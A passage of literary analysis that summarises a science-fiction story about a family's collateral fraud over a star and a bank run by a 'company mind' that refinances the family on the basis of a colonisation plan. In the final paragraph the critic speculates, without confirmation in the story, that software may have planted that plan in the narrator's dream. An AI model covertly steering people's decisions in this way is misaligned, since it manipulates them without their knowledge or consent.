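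Adversarial Metanoia's *collateral dreams* combines the themes of money and machine intelligence most fully. The narrator has just become chairperson of a "lineage", a family that runs itself like a company. The lineage owns a star and a species of bacteria, and it owes a lot of money to a bank run by a "company mind".

After the father's death, the narrator decrypts the family's records and finds a fraud. The star was valuable as collateral because it had a large rocky planet, but the planet turned out to lie well outside the zone where life is likely. The family bribed four astronomers over two decades to keep this out of the public record. It then bought the rights to a hardy microbe from the melting permafrost. The microbe proved useful, but so did a hundred others owned by better-advised competitors. The collateral is now almost worthless, the bank knows it, and the loan comes up for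 renewal the next day. The narrator begins to suspect that the father killed himself out of shame.

The family could consult a "deep avatar" of the dead man, apparently a simulation of his mind. The narrator can afford it but is too angry to start the conversation and goes to bed. In a dream, short, very strong creatures with shining green eyes live in black pyramids under a sky full of stars.

At noon the bank asks for new collateral or control of everything the family has. The narrator offers it a plan based on the dream. The family will use the bacteria to breed descendants who can live on cold planets, and will own the means of settling those planets. The bank thinks for five seconds, longer than the narrator has ever known a company to take. Then it agrees, lends more money and supplies a list of experts for the family to "hire or adopt".

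The bank is polite and breaks no rules. Its power comes from a contract, and the closest the story could come to an AI takeover is a foreclosure. People do all the lying, whereas in the 2015 essay they made their products lie for them. After seeing through the old lie, the bank is still willing to finance a new story that the narrator thinks nobody really believes, "not even the bank". The plan only has to be attractive enough to support the debt. The burden would fall on people not yet born, some of whom would be "born fated to go" to the cold worlds if anyone called on them.

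A reader who knows the Facebook essay, in which Rinesi imagined software that shapes decisions before people make them, might wonder whether someone planted the idea in the narrator's dream. The dream comes the night before the deadline and contains a business plan that the bank likes. The narrator feels no fear during the negotiation and later calls this certainty "unwarranted". Almost the whole family accepts the plan, including the younger members whom the narrator expected to refuse. Nothing in the story confirms that the idea was planted, and the dream may simply be a dream. The narrator has come to want the dream to be true, and ends by hoping that the reader has green eyes and lives on a planet of the family's own star.
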